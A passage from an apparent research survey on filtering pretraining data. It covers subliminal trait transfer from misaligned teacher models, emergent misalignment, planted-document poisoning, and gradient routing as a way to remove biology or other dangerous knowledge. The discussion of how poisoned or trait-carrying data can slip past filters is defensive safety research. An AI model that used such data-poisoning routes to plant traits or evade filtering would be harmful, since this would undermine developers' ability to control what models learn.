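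Language models can infer some information that their training data only implies. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five tasks in which researchers fine-tuned models on such data. The models could then state the implied information directly and use it in other tasks, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models can work out a hidden value from clues scattered across their training data.

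Facts can be hard to remove by filtering training data. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued a model's pretraining on Persian text. When they removed only the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace, the model still predicted many of the facts correctly in Persian. Removing the text about each fact's subject, which made up 8.5% of Persian tokens, worked better. Removing a similar amount of random text did not have the same effect, so the smaller corpus alone did not explain the improvement. The model could also draw on what it had learned in English, so its remaining knowledge did not necessarily come from combining Persian documents.

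Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply this concern to biological weapons. They argue that a model might learn enough from general biology even if a filter removed everything about weapons, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. O'Brien and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their filtered models scored near chance on one version of a dual-use biology exam, though a larger model might infer more from the remaining text.

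*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a small number of deliberately planted documents can influence a model, so a filter's high average recall does not guarantee safety.

### Which filters could detect these effects

The table shows what each family of filters could detect in principle.

| Effect | Text features | Representations | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
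| Subliminal learning | Not from meaning; perhaps from unusual number frequencies | Possibly, by comparing models before and after training | Possibly, if someone already suspects the trait |
| Emergent misalignment | Only if the filter looks for errors or bad advice | Possibly, from changes in the model's activations | Yes, given examples of the misbehaviour |
| Knowledge combined across documents | Only by removing a whole subject | Only by removing a whole subject | Possibly, but each document may contribute very little |

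Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies carry some of the subliminal signal. They replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These numbers still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A filter could look for unusual frequencies, but it would need a similar unbiased model for comparison and would miss any signal in the order of the numbers.

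Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune separate copies of a base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the parameters change. A trait that affects all of the teacher's output should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the changes from learning different tasks should vary. The method calculates S⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the average change and S is a matrix measuring how much the changes vary between datasets. If the changes in different directions are uncorrelated, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

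In an invented example with four datasets, the changes related to coding skill are 1, 9, 2 and 8, and the changes related to a trait are 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The coding changes have a larger average (5, compared with 1) but also a larger variance (12.5, compared with 0.005). Dividing average by variance gives 0.4 for coding and 200 for the trait, so the trait ranks much higher.

The researchers then exaggerate this direction until the model mentions the trait in unrelated answers. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with seven tasks, they identified animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. But the method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, and someone still has to judge whether the result is harmful. It also needs several datasets from one known teacher, which a web crawl does not provide.

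To use influence scores, a developer must first suspect a particular trait, and even a developer who suspects the right one may miss some of the effects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also make related traits more likely in the student.

For emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues have shown that influence scores can find some of the most damaging examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning changed a model's activations in similar ways for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. This is some evidence that a filter could also use a model's representations, but the study did not use these changes to choose which data to remove.

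### Training that tolerates missed documents

Instead of trying to find every harmful document, a developer can limit the effect of those the filter misses. Gradient routing does this by directing harmful knowledge into a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking:

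1. Reserve a small part of each layer for harmful knowledge. In their smallest main experiment, the researchers reserved 64 of 2,048 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different words.
2. Divide the training documents into those labelled harmful, those labelled harmless and those without a reliable label.
3. For a document labelled harmful, use the whole network to predict its words but update only the reserved part.
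4. For a document labelled harmless, switch off the reserved part and update the rest, so that the rest learns to work alone.
5. For an unlabelled document, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set all the reserved parameters to zero.

Unlabelled harmful documents tend to affect mainly the reserved part, even though training doesn't restrict their effects to it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Suppose a model predicts a number in a virology text by adding the outputs of the reserved part and the rest of the network, and the correct number is 10. If labelled documents have already trained the reserved part to output 9, an unlabelled document leaves an error of only 1, so the rest of the network has little to learn from it.

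Absorption can extend beyond the labelled material. When Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activations, related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

### Comparisons with filtering

The table compares gradient routing with ordinary data filtering when some labels are missing or wrong.

| Study | Parameters | Material to remove | Missing labels | Result compared with filtering |
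|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 28 million | Children's stories that mention forests or trees | Various shares | Removed more whenever labels were incomplete, but harmed other abilities |
| Shilov and colleagues | 64 million | Spanish | Various shares | Removed more whenever labels were missing |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Unknown; labels came from a real classifier | Removed more, but needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training |
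| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | 50% of all training data | Removed much more |

In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the network. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model learned from 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

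965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. With this method, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed at or below about 2%, even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which suggests that the method may work better in larger ones. But the method made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

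Spanish is easy to separate from English, so the biology experiment is more informative. Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia, using its automatic topic labels. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model trained with their method was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one.

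This result is also relevant to knowledge spread across documents. Medical articles contain some biology, and the model with the reserved part learned less of it than the weakly filtered model did, while losing less medical knowledge than the strictly filtered one. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model whose biology knowledge had been removed after training by a standard method took only 13 million.

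Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method that uses a separate removable module for each field. They measured remaining knowledge as the share of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict equally well (lower is better). With half the data unlabelled, this share was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well.

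With complete labels, the methods also gave similar results on models of up to five billion parameters. The alternative to filtering took about as much compute as one ordinary training run, whereas filtering required a separate run for each of five combinations of abilities. A developer who needs only one version would not save compute this way.

### Why the method still needs labels

Gradient routing reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but someone still has to decide what the first labelled documents should contain. Those documents act as a definition of harm, as seed examples do in other filters that use them.

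It also matters which labels are missing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes the random label errors in earlier work from systematic blind spots. If a classifier misses a random half of all virology papers, the labelled half still resembles the rest, but if it misses all hate speech in coded language, the reserved part of the model may never learn the features that would absorb such text. The "California" result suggests that absorption can cover some related material, but does not show how far this extends. The 2026 paper tested systematic blind spots in models of up to eight billion parameters, but only during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on already pretrained models.

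None of these studies tested gradient routing on subliminal learning. A number sequence generated by a misaligned teacher model may have little in common with documents labelled harmful, so the part of the model reserved for harmful content might not absorb its effect. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with gradient routing could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models.
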